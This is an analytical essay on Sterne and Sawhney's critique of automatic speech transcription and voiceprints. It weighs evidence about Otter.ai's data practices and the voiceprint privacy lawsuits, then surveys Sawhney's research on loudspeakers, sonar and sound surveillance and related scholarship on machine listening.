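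To recognise Speaker 1 next week, a task called speaker identification, the program has to store a voiceprint. Suppose this is the average of A and C, (0.85, 0.25), saved under the name Anna. If a new segment at the next meeting has the values (0.7, 0.4), it scores 0.97 against the voiceprint, so the software labels it "Anna".

"Speaker 1" labels are therefore evidence of diarization, not of stored profiles. If anything, a number instead of a name suggests that the software hasn't matched the voice to a named profile. The transcript Sterne and Sawhney print from one of their own meetings is inconsistent about how many people are talking. Names in a Zoom transcript wouldn't prove much either, because Zoom can trace each sound to a participant's connection and add the name without analysing the voice.

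Better evidence that Otter.ai could identify people comes from *Otter.ai Releases Secure Live Interactive Transcripts Support*, an April 2020 press release in which the company said it had developed its own technology for diarization and speaker identification. Ordinary speech recognition can also produce data that identifies a speaker. Mondaq's *Illinois State Court Grants Certification of BIPA Class* describes a lawsuit over Apple's assistant Siri, in which the court noted that the software computes vectors from every utterance that can identify the speaker. A company that does diarization may therefore only have to keep such data to have a voiceprint, and outsiders can't see whether it has done so. Sterne and Sawhney were right to worry about this, but they had no source for "millions".

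### How good is the science?

Sterne and Sawhney also say that voiceprints are a much less developed science than fingerprints, and that forensic scientists disagree about what a voiceprint is. Engineers measure speaker recognition by its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system is as likely to accept a different speaker as to reject the same one. On VoxCeleb, a standard test made from celebrity interviews on YouTube, good systems had reached about 1% by 2020. Background noise, distant microphones and clips a few seconds long can make the rate several times higher.

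Whether a 1% error rate is good depends on how many people the system has to choose from. A stranger's voice would falsely match at least one of 20 colleagues' voiceprints about one time in five, but with a million voiceprints it would falsely match about 10,000. So the claim that the science is weak is wrong about telling a few colleagues apart on decent microphones, and much closer to right about picking a stranger out of millions by voice alone. A meeting assistant has the easier task, because the calendar invitation shows who is likely to attend.

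### Owning "the Machine Learning"

The article also uses Otter.ai's terms of service from April 2021 as evidence. Customers kept ownership of their "User Content" and could delete their recordings permanently, but they got no rights in "the Machine Learning" that the company generated while providing the service. Sterne and Sawhney conclude that Otter.ai claimed to own each speaker's profile and denied the speaker any right to it.

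That reads a lot into the clause. In Sterne's sound piece *We Otter Not*, a voice reads out the definition of "Machine Learning" as systems that generate statistics, calibrate data models and improve algorithms while they process users' content. Software companies commonly write such clauses so that customers can't claim a share of a model their data helped to improve. A speaker profile might count as something generated during that processing, but neither the clause nor the definition mentions voiceprints.

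Other parts of the terms seem more troubling. Otter.ai took a worldwide, royalty-free licence to modify, transform and distribute users' content. The terms also left ownership with the customer, who may be only one of the speakers. If Sterne uploaded a seminar, he would be the customer, even though his students did much of the talking.

Sterne and Sawhney also inferred that the company had no interest in the content of speech. Its later privacy policy contradicts this. According to the complaint in *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), the company told users in its September 2024 policy that it trained its AI on "de-identified" recordings and on transcripts that might contain personal information, and that it kept personal information for as long as its purposes required. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) points out that one of those purposes was training, which has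 no real end date. By 2024, Otter.ai was openly doing much of what Sterne and Sawhney had suspected in 2021, though these passages don't mention voiceprints.

The article's guess about hidden workers has held up less well. Some transcripts took longer to arrive than the recordings lasted, and Sterne and Sawhney thought it likely that Otter.ai paid people well below minimum wage to correct them. They admit they can't be certain and report that the company said machines did all the work. They base their suspicion on studies of other AI firms that turned out to rely on low-paid workers. The 2024 policy does mention people manually reviewing recordings, but only with the user's explicit permission and to improve training data. The transcript they print also doesn't look as if anyone corrected it, since it contains the phrase "DDP Maria Mar Tia", which is probably the software's rendering of Sandeep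 Mertia, a scholar the article cites.

When Sterne and Sawhney wrote, Otter.ai relied on venture capital, and they suspected it was betting on the future value of its data. According to Brewer's complaint, by March 2025 the company had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue and claimed 25 million users. Customers evidently pay for its transcription, whatever the stored speech turns out to be worth.

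### The lawsuits

Justin Brewer, a Californian with no Otter.ai account, joined a Zoom meeting in February 2025 in which another participant was using Otter Notetaker, the company's meeting bot. He sued Otter.ai on 15 August. Brewer alleges that the bot asks only the host for permission, if anyone, that advance notices to other participants are off by default, and that only the host can disable the bot during a meeting. He contrasts this with Read.ai, a rival that lets anyone in the meeting stop the recording.

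Eleven days later Jasper and Michael Walker sued under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires written permission before a company collects a voiceprint. MLex's *Otter.ai faces US biometric privacy lawsuit over Zoom voiceprint collection* (2025) reports their allegation that Otter.ai captures "speaker identification data" in Zoom meetings and keeps it indefinitely. *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*, in the federal court for Northern California, now combines four such suits. UC Today reports that none of the plaintiffs was an Otter.ai customer. They allege in their joint complaint that Otter.ai uses voiceprints to recognise speakers from one meeting to the next, which is the stored-profile step in the example above.

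Otter.ai answers that it merely provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host, and that the plaintiffs have suffered no concrete injury, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). If the first defence is right, the bot is like a tape recorder in the host's hands, and Otter.ai isn't a separate listener. But in August 2026 Judge Eumi K. Lee found it plausible that Otter.ai was a third-party eavesdropper, because the plaintiffs alleged that it kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, including machine learning. Her reasoning is close to the article's closing question, "Who is this for?"

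Lee let the federal and California wiretapping claims and the Illinois voiceprint claims proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) adds that several plaintiffs hadn't adequately pleaded a reasonable expectation of privacy.

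These are all still allegations. At this stage a judge asks whether the claims would succeed if the plaintiffs' account were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Otter.ai holds any voiceprints. Brewer's complaint also concerns the Notetaker bot, not Zoom's built-in captions, and his proposed nationwide class begins in August 2023. Even a complete victory for the plaintiffs wouldn't prove what happened to the captions of 2020–2021. But the suits could force the company to disclose what it stores about speakers, which Sterne and Sawhney had no way to find out.

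### Could identify, or agreed to it

Two 2026 rulings about Meta show how much the outcome depends on which law a plaintiff uses. In *Delgado v. Meta*, an Illinois Facebook user alleged that the company had collected her voiceprint through audio features on Facebook and Messenger. Meta replied that it had only recordings and had never used them to identify her. Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case. According to Barnes & Thornburg, she held that the Illinois law applies if the company could use the data to identify the speaker, even if the speaker never formally enrolled their voice. She declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

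This is close to Sterne and Sawhney's view that a stored voice is open to later analysis. It also creates a difficulty that Meta raised when it asked to appeal, according to MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026). If the ability to convert a recording is enough, an ordinary recording might count as a voiceprint just because its owner has the right software. In the example above, a firm that deleted all four vectors but kept the audio could still be liable.

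On 15 September Judge Charles Breyer dismissed a different suit, in which Nicholas Robinson accused Meta of breaking an anti-hacking law by collecting his voiceprint on Messenger. MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026) reports that Breyer found Robinson had consented by accepting the terms of service. Sterne and Sawhney would object that few people can realistically refuse such terms. Breyer's reasoning would also be hard to apply to people who never had an Otter.ai account and so never accepted its terms.

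Some universities have discouraged the use of Otter.ai. SUNY Brockport ended campus support because employees were sending university information to a company with which the university had no contract (*BITS Otter.ai Detailed Data Privacy Concerns*). Ohio State steered staff to the transcription in Zoom and Microsoft Teams, which notify attendees when someone is recording (*Otter.ai and your privacy*, 2025).

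That may only move the problem to Zoom. In September 2026 two people sued Zoom under the Illinois law over AI Companion, its own transcription and summary tool. In *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*, Richards (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say they gave a Zoom developer tool a meeting recording and some short, unlabelled voice samples, and that it matched each sample to the right person. If the account is accurate, the tool can link voices across recordings. But the plaintiffs supplied the samples, so the test doesn't show that Zoom keeps voice profiles of its own.

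### Six students out of fourteen

Sterne's use of automatic captions in his own courses supports the article's claim that people can't easily refuse a service that others need, though it may also look inconsistent.

*We Otter Not* approaches the same problem through consent. Sterne asked the 14 students in a seminar on disability and technology whether he could use the sound of their voices, though not their words. He asked after posting their grades so that nobody would feel pressure to agree. Six consented. He turned their voices into a droning choir and unintelligible chatter, interrupted by readings from Otter.ai's terms. He wrote that if Otter.ai had to follow the same rules, "it would not have millions of voices to process."

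The number is weak evidence because fourteen students is a small group, some may not have answered, and an artwork is less useful to them than captions. More of them might have agreed to a transcript that a classmate needed. But the exercise does show how much a default matters. If recording that class had required everyone's permission, as California law requires for confidential conversations, one refusal would have stopped it. A student who needed captions could then have lost them because of a classmate's reasonable choice.

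### Paying a person to type

Sterne and Sawhney propose fairly paid human transcribers for meetings, alongside Mobile Vaani for people who can't read. Zoom already let hosts assign someone to type captions. Sterne and Sawhney ask why hiring people to do this seemed so far-fetched during mass unemployment.

Cost is one obstacle to using human captioners. Professional live captioning often costs between $130 and $250 an hour, so a course that meets for three hours a week over thirteen weeks would need roughly $5,000 to $10,000. A university can afford that for students with a documented need, but hardly for every class, and informal meetings would usually go without. The other obstacle is skill. People commonly speak at around 150 words a minute, far faster than most people type, so an unemployed person couldn't work as a live captioner without training. Correcting transcripts afterwards would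 be easier to staff, but it wouldn't help anyone follow the meeting as it happened.

A good captioner is still the better choice for a deaf participant, and can ask a speaker to repeat a name. The better choice for privacy is less clear. A captioner hears everything, which might be unwelcome in a counselling session or a small support group, but they can sign a confidentiality agreement and needn't keep a recording.

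The article gives little attention to automatic captioning that doesn't keep the audio. Speech recognition can run on a participant's own computer. A university that prefers an outside service can require the company by contract to delete the audio after transcription and not to train on the words or build voiceprints. Captions would still contain mistakes, and someone would have to check that the company followed the contract. But a student who can't hear the lecture could read along without giving anyone a lasting copy of the class's voices.

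## The authors' other work on sound and listening

Sawhney had been studying voice technology in India for several years before the Kalfou article appeared. From 2017 she worked with Sarai, a media research programme in Delhi. Liquid Architecture's profile of her describes fieldwork there on voice interfaces in law and telecommunications. In *Amplification and Listening Publics in Urban India*, Sawhney recalls that her early research covered speech recognition and voice biometrics, software that checks people's identity by their voice. In 2018 she turned to loudspeakers and the crowds who listen to them.

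### Loudspeakers in the Metro and at the Kumbh

In *Infrastructure of life*, Sawhney (2022) examines public address systems in the Delhi Metro and at the Kumbh, a Hindu pilgrimage. More than 5 million people ride the metro each day, and the 2019 Kumbh drew over 240 million visitors to Allahabad in about two months. She did fieldwork for about a year, interviewed the people who build, sell, maintain and speak through the loudspeakers, and read official reports on earlier Kumbhs.

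Other scholars have mostly treated loudspeakers as noise, propaganda or weapons. Sawhney argues that they are also an "infrastructure of life", because in an emergency a single voice can direct thousands of people at once. Much of her evidence is technical, such as how the Metro ranks its announcements. A microphone on the platform overrides the operations centre, which overrides the station control room, which overrides the recorded announcements. Priority depends on where an accident is most likely. Two amplifiers power the speakers on each side of a platform, so some speakers keep working if one amplifier fails, and a standby amplifier can take over.

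The trains' announcement system runs on batteries in case the power fails. When a passenger calls the driver, the routine announcements stop. Garima Bhadauria, the engineer who supervises the system's upkeep, worries that a driver might mishear a sick passenger who wants paracetamol and send an antihistamine. "You cannot deal with their condition through guesswork," she told Sawhney. That is a good standard for judging the software in the Kalfou article, because its output is always a guess.

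The Kumbh's loudspeaker network grew after a stampede in 1954 that, by Sawhney's account, killed more than a thousand people. The firm that supplies the loudspeakers installed two in 1942 and more than 6,700 in 2019. On the holiest day that year, when over 30 million people bathed, a senior police officer spent the night at a microphone telling bathers to move on and let others in.

The loudspeakers also reunite families. Since 1946 volunteers at a camp have written down the names of lost people by hand and read them out across the fair, preferably in the lost person's first language. In 2019 a computerised service joined them. It recorded people's photographs and addresses on a form developed with the police, matched lost people with found people across 15 centres, and used a synthetic voice to announce anyone still missing after three hours. Both services help people, but the second does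 so by building a profile of each person. Sawhney notes this contrast without developing it, though it is close to the subject of her next article.

Everyone within range has to listen, since nobody in the crowd can turn the loudspeakers off, but Sawhney is more interested in how differently these people hear. She uses the term "differential listening" to describe how age, language, literacy and hearing affect what someone gets from an announcement. Metro staff invite complaints and have changed announcements in response, even correcting the pronunciation of some words. Sawhney treats this as a way for listeners to shape the announcement system.

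That seems generous to a system that also repeatedly broadcasts instructions not to sit on the floor. Sawhney acknowledges research showing that the Metro serves the middle and upper classes rather than the urban poor, and that the Kumbh has been a site of Hindu majoritarian propaganda. But she deliberately separates the ethics of the sound workers from the politics of the state that employs them.

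Her interviews are good evidence of what these workers care about, but weaker evidence that loudspeakers save lives, because the interviewees are describing their own work and she doesn't compare emergencies with and without announcements. She concedes that the systems sometimes fail and that people still die in stampedes. Her claim that sound is the "only means" of managing crowds is also too strong. In 1938 the railway printed animals and other pictures on pilgrims' tickets to guide people who couldn't read to the right train, and deaf pilgrims could have used these pictures too.

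Sawhney was revising the article in May 2021, during India's second wave of COVID-19. The government had allowed the Kumbh fair to go ahead, and about 9 million pilgrims had attended in April. She added a bitter endnote calling the fair a super-spreader event and a major reason for the deaths that followed. Her later work gives the state more attention.

### Capture All

Between 2020 and 2022, Sawhney and the curator Laura McLean ran *Capture All: A Sonic Investigation*, a joint project of Sarai and the Melbourne sound-art organisation Liquid Architecture. Sarai's *Capture All* describes online workshops with six artists and writers, held across four time zones during the pandemic. Their work appeared in August 2022 as a special issue of the journal *Disclaimer*. The project's questions included how companies extract and profit from sonic data. Liquid Architecture's *Sarai x LA* lists voice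 interfaces, biometrics and forensic listening among the project's interests.

The essay most relevant to the Kalfou article is *The Search for Hassaina's Song and Other Phonophanies*, published in Disclaimer. In it, the artist Suvani Suri writes about the gramophone recordings of the Linguistic Survey of India, which the colonial administrator George Grierson led. The recordings, made between about 1914 and 1928, cover 97 languages and dialects on 242 discs. Grierson wanted samples he could compare, so the survey collected the parable of the Prodigal Son in many languages. He chose it partly because it contains all three personal pronouns and the past, present and future tenses. Modern speech corpora often use prepared text too, because collectors then don't have to pay anyone to transcribe the recordings.

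Suri treats the survey as both extraction and surveillance. She supports this by wrongly tracing "survey", as well as "surveil", to the French *veiller*, to keep watch. "Survey" goes back to a verb meaning "to see". Her history of the discs is better evidence. They were found in a forgotten trunk at the British Library, and a library in Chicago put them online. When Suri asked for access, they had been offline since a server failure in 2018. This case fits Sterne and Sawhney's warning that recording a language doesn't return it to its speakers.

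One speaker, the Sanskrit scholar Ganganath Jha, did manage to set terms. According to a magazine report that Suri quotes, he objected to a non-Brahmin operator hearing him recite, and the two sides agreed that he would speak into a horn in one room while the operator sat in another. Jha's caste and learning allowed him to bargain, which most of the people on the discs presumably couldn't do. His demand also rested on caste exclusion, so a speaker's control over who may listen doesn't always promote equality. Suri mixes such reports with invention, including a dream of Grierson's and voice assistants that speak in tongues. The essay works best as a way of imagining what it was like to speak into the horn.

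Disclaimer's *Echoes from an Anechoic Chamber*, by the anthropologist and poet Uzma Falak, presents anonymous memories of military rule in Kashmir. One witness recalls a game teenagers played, guessing who was shooting from the sound. Sporadic .303 shots meant the paramilitary police, and bursts from an AK-47 meant the militants. The teenagers were asking Eidsheim's acousmatic question about guns, and they had good reason to want a correct answer. The same witness describes soldiers parading men past jeeps in which masked informers sat. A honk meant the army would take that man away. No software was involved, which fits Sterne and Sawhney's view that the politics of identification came before the machines.

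### Where the diagram came from

The Kalfou article's diagram of one voice signal branching into guesses about the speaker came out of Sawhney's fieldwork interviews with computer scientists in India. These interviews may well date from her years at Sarai, where she was studying the same technologies.

Sterne and Sawhney call the diagram an interpretation of how a voice can be analysed. It is a useful picture of what engineers think they could extract, but it doesn't show that one system makes all these guesses, or that any of them is reliable. The main text also doesn't quote the interviewees. In *Infrastructure of life*, readers hear Bhadauria explain her own priorities and can disagree with Sawhney about them. They can't do this with the engineers behind the diagram, who might have said that they only wanted to transcribe Marathi and had no interest in lie detection. A few quotations would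 have helped to show whether the will to datafy came from the engineers or from their employers and funders.

### From telephones to the Indian Ocean

Sawhney began her doctorate at McGill University with a project called *Acoustic State: Sound and Surveillance in Postcolonial India*. The university described it as a history of audio surveillance across technologies such as telephones and sonar. The project dealt with state control over both people and territory. Her writing on surveillance for the public included a 2020 article in *The Wire* on Indian news media's use of leaked evidence and illegal surveillance.

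By the time of a later McGill profile, Sawhney's thesis was titled *Audible Waters: Sounding and Surveilling the Indian Ocean*. It now focused on sonar, previously one example among several, and no longer covered telephones. She is now turning the project into a book that also covers marine conservation, industrial fishing and the search for oil and gas.

The sea is a good place to study listening because light and radio waves fade quickly in it, while sound can travel a long way. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo. If $c$ is the speed of sound in seawater, about 1,500 metres per second, and the echo returns after $t$ seconds, the distance to the object is

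$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

An echo after four seconds therefore means an object three kilometres away. Passive sonar only listens, often for the engine and propeller noise that helps navies tell one type of vessel from another when they try to identify a submarine.

Sawhney argues that such listening helps turn a stretch of water into territory. A state can't build a fence in deep water, so its control of borders there depends heavily on detecting what crosses them. In *Aqua Audibilis*, an article for the journal *Cultural Studies*, she calls these "sonic borders".

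*Acoustic State*, the Kalfou article and *Audible Waters* all examine listening as a means of state control, while *Infrastructure of life* deliberately focuses on other subjects. Throughout her work, Sawhney pays attention to equipment and to the people or places that equipment makes it possible to address, identify or govern.

The ocean project differs most from the Kalfou article in what the machines listen to. The article relies heavily on consent and on speakers' rights over recordings of their voices, and neither idea transfers easily to a whale or a foreign submarine. Fishing crews whose boats a navy tracks by sound might object on grounds of privacy or livelihood, but nobody asks a crew's permission before listening to their boat's engine. So the ocean project needs a different account of what is wrong with unwanted listening. Such listening may not always be wrong, since a hydrophone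 that helps ships avoid whales is also a form of surveillance.

Sawhney still studies the voice. University of Colorado Boulder's *Sawhney, Mehak* lists three current projects, including the ocean book. Another concerns the environmental impact of AI, especially the water that data centres use for cooling. The third covers speech recognition and voice analysis together with bioacoustics, the study of animal sounds. Combining these makes technical sense because software can sort birdsong and human speech by similar methods. It might also clarify the Kalfou argument by separating objections to any automated listening from those that apply only when the source is a person.

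### Sterne's question about the term

Sterne came to machine listening after studying automated music mastering, the final adjustment of a recording before release, with the historian Elena Razlogova. They wrote two articles about it, including one on LANDR, a Montreal company that masters music with AI. Sterne also wrote about his own voice, which changed when surgery paralysed one of his vocal cords. He sometimes needed a portable amplifier to teach, which gave him reason to doubt that a voice is a fixed sign of who someone is.

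Sterne (2022), in *Is Machine Listening Listening?*, asks whether "listening" is the right word for what machines do. The essay appeared in *communication +1* in October, the same autumn as the Kalfou article. If the word is right, a recogniser does something comparable to what a person does when listening to a friend. Otherwise, "listening" is a flattering name for measurement and statistics, and critics who use it are repeating the industry's advertising.

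The Kalfou article makes it hard to say either that machines listen or that they don't. Sterne and Sawhney write that listening can't be handed over entirely to computers, because people still decide what the sorting and prediction are for, and this counts against a plain yes. But they also distrust any neat contrast between human and machine listening, and they quote the Indigenous sound scholar Dylan Robinson on "becoming no longer sure what listening is". That uncertainty makes it hard to say confidently that machines don't listen.

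The dispute over whether machines can listen matters less to Sterne and Sawhney's argument than it might seem. They define machine listening broadly enough to include music and ambient sound, but confine their argument to human speech. The harms they describe don't depend on whether software can be said to listen. If a bank's software wrongly rejects a customer's voice, the effect on the customer is the same whether the software listened or merely calculated.

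### Later scholarship

Published responses to the Kalfou article are hard to find. The two recent works closest to it are better read as parallel arguments than as replies.

Neville's 2026 dissertation begins with Whisper, the speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022, which handles te reo Māori and Hawaiian. Papa Reo, an Indigenous team that builds language technology, objected that OpenAI had probably taken recordings of these languages from sites such as YouTube without the communities' consent. Neville concludes that Whisper appears inclusive but silences Indigenous authority over language, which is very close to Sterne and Sawhney's thesis.

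It is also a better example of extraction than the Marathi study, whose speakers agreed to take part and were paid. The speakers of te reo also got little in return. Neville reports that Whisper got 73% of words wrong in te reo, while Papa Reo's own system, built under Māori rules about data, got 53% wrong. Neither rate is good enough for dictation.

Neville also examines apps that infer health from the voice, and charts how the functions offered by the companies NeuroLex and Sonde Health changed from year to year. If the companies kept adding uses for the same sort of recording, that would support Sterne and Sawhney's fear that recordings will be reused later.

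The other work, Parker's *The Planetization of Machine Listening* (2025), examines conservation projects that use software to monitor animals and habitats by sound. Parker expects this monitoring to spread worldwide, partly because it already depends on large technology companies and gives them an easy way to look green. If markets for biodiversity grow, investors will also have a direct financial interest in measuring biodiversity.

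That gives Parker's prediction a mechanism that people can check, which the will to datafy lacks. His second argument, that the ambition to automate listening reinforces itself under capitalism, is harder to test. Parker doesn't reject the technology altogether, and ends with notes towards a "less 'hungry'", more local form of it. The word "hungry" echoes Robinson's book *Hungry Listening*, which Sterne and Sawhney both discussed in a published dialogue in 2020.

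These scholars form a fairly small circle. Parker co-founded the research group Machine Listening, which interviewed Sterne and Razlogova in August 2022. Liquid Architecture supported both the group and *Capture All*. Agreement among people who share workshops and reading lists is weaker support than agreement reached independently. A detailed reply from someone who builds speech recognisers for Indian languages would be a much harder test of the Kalfou article.
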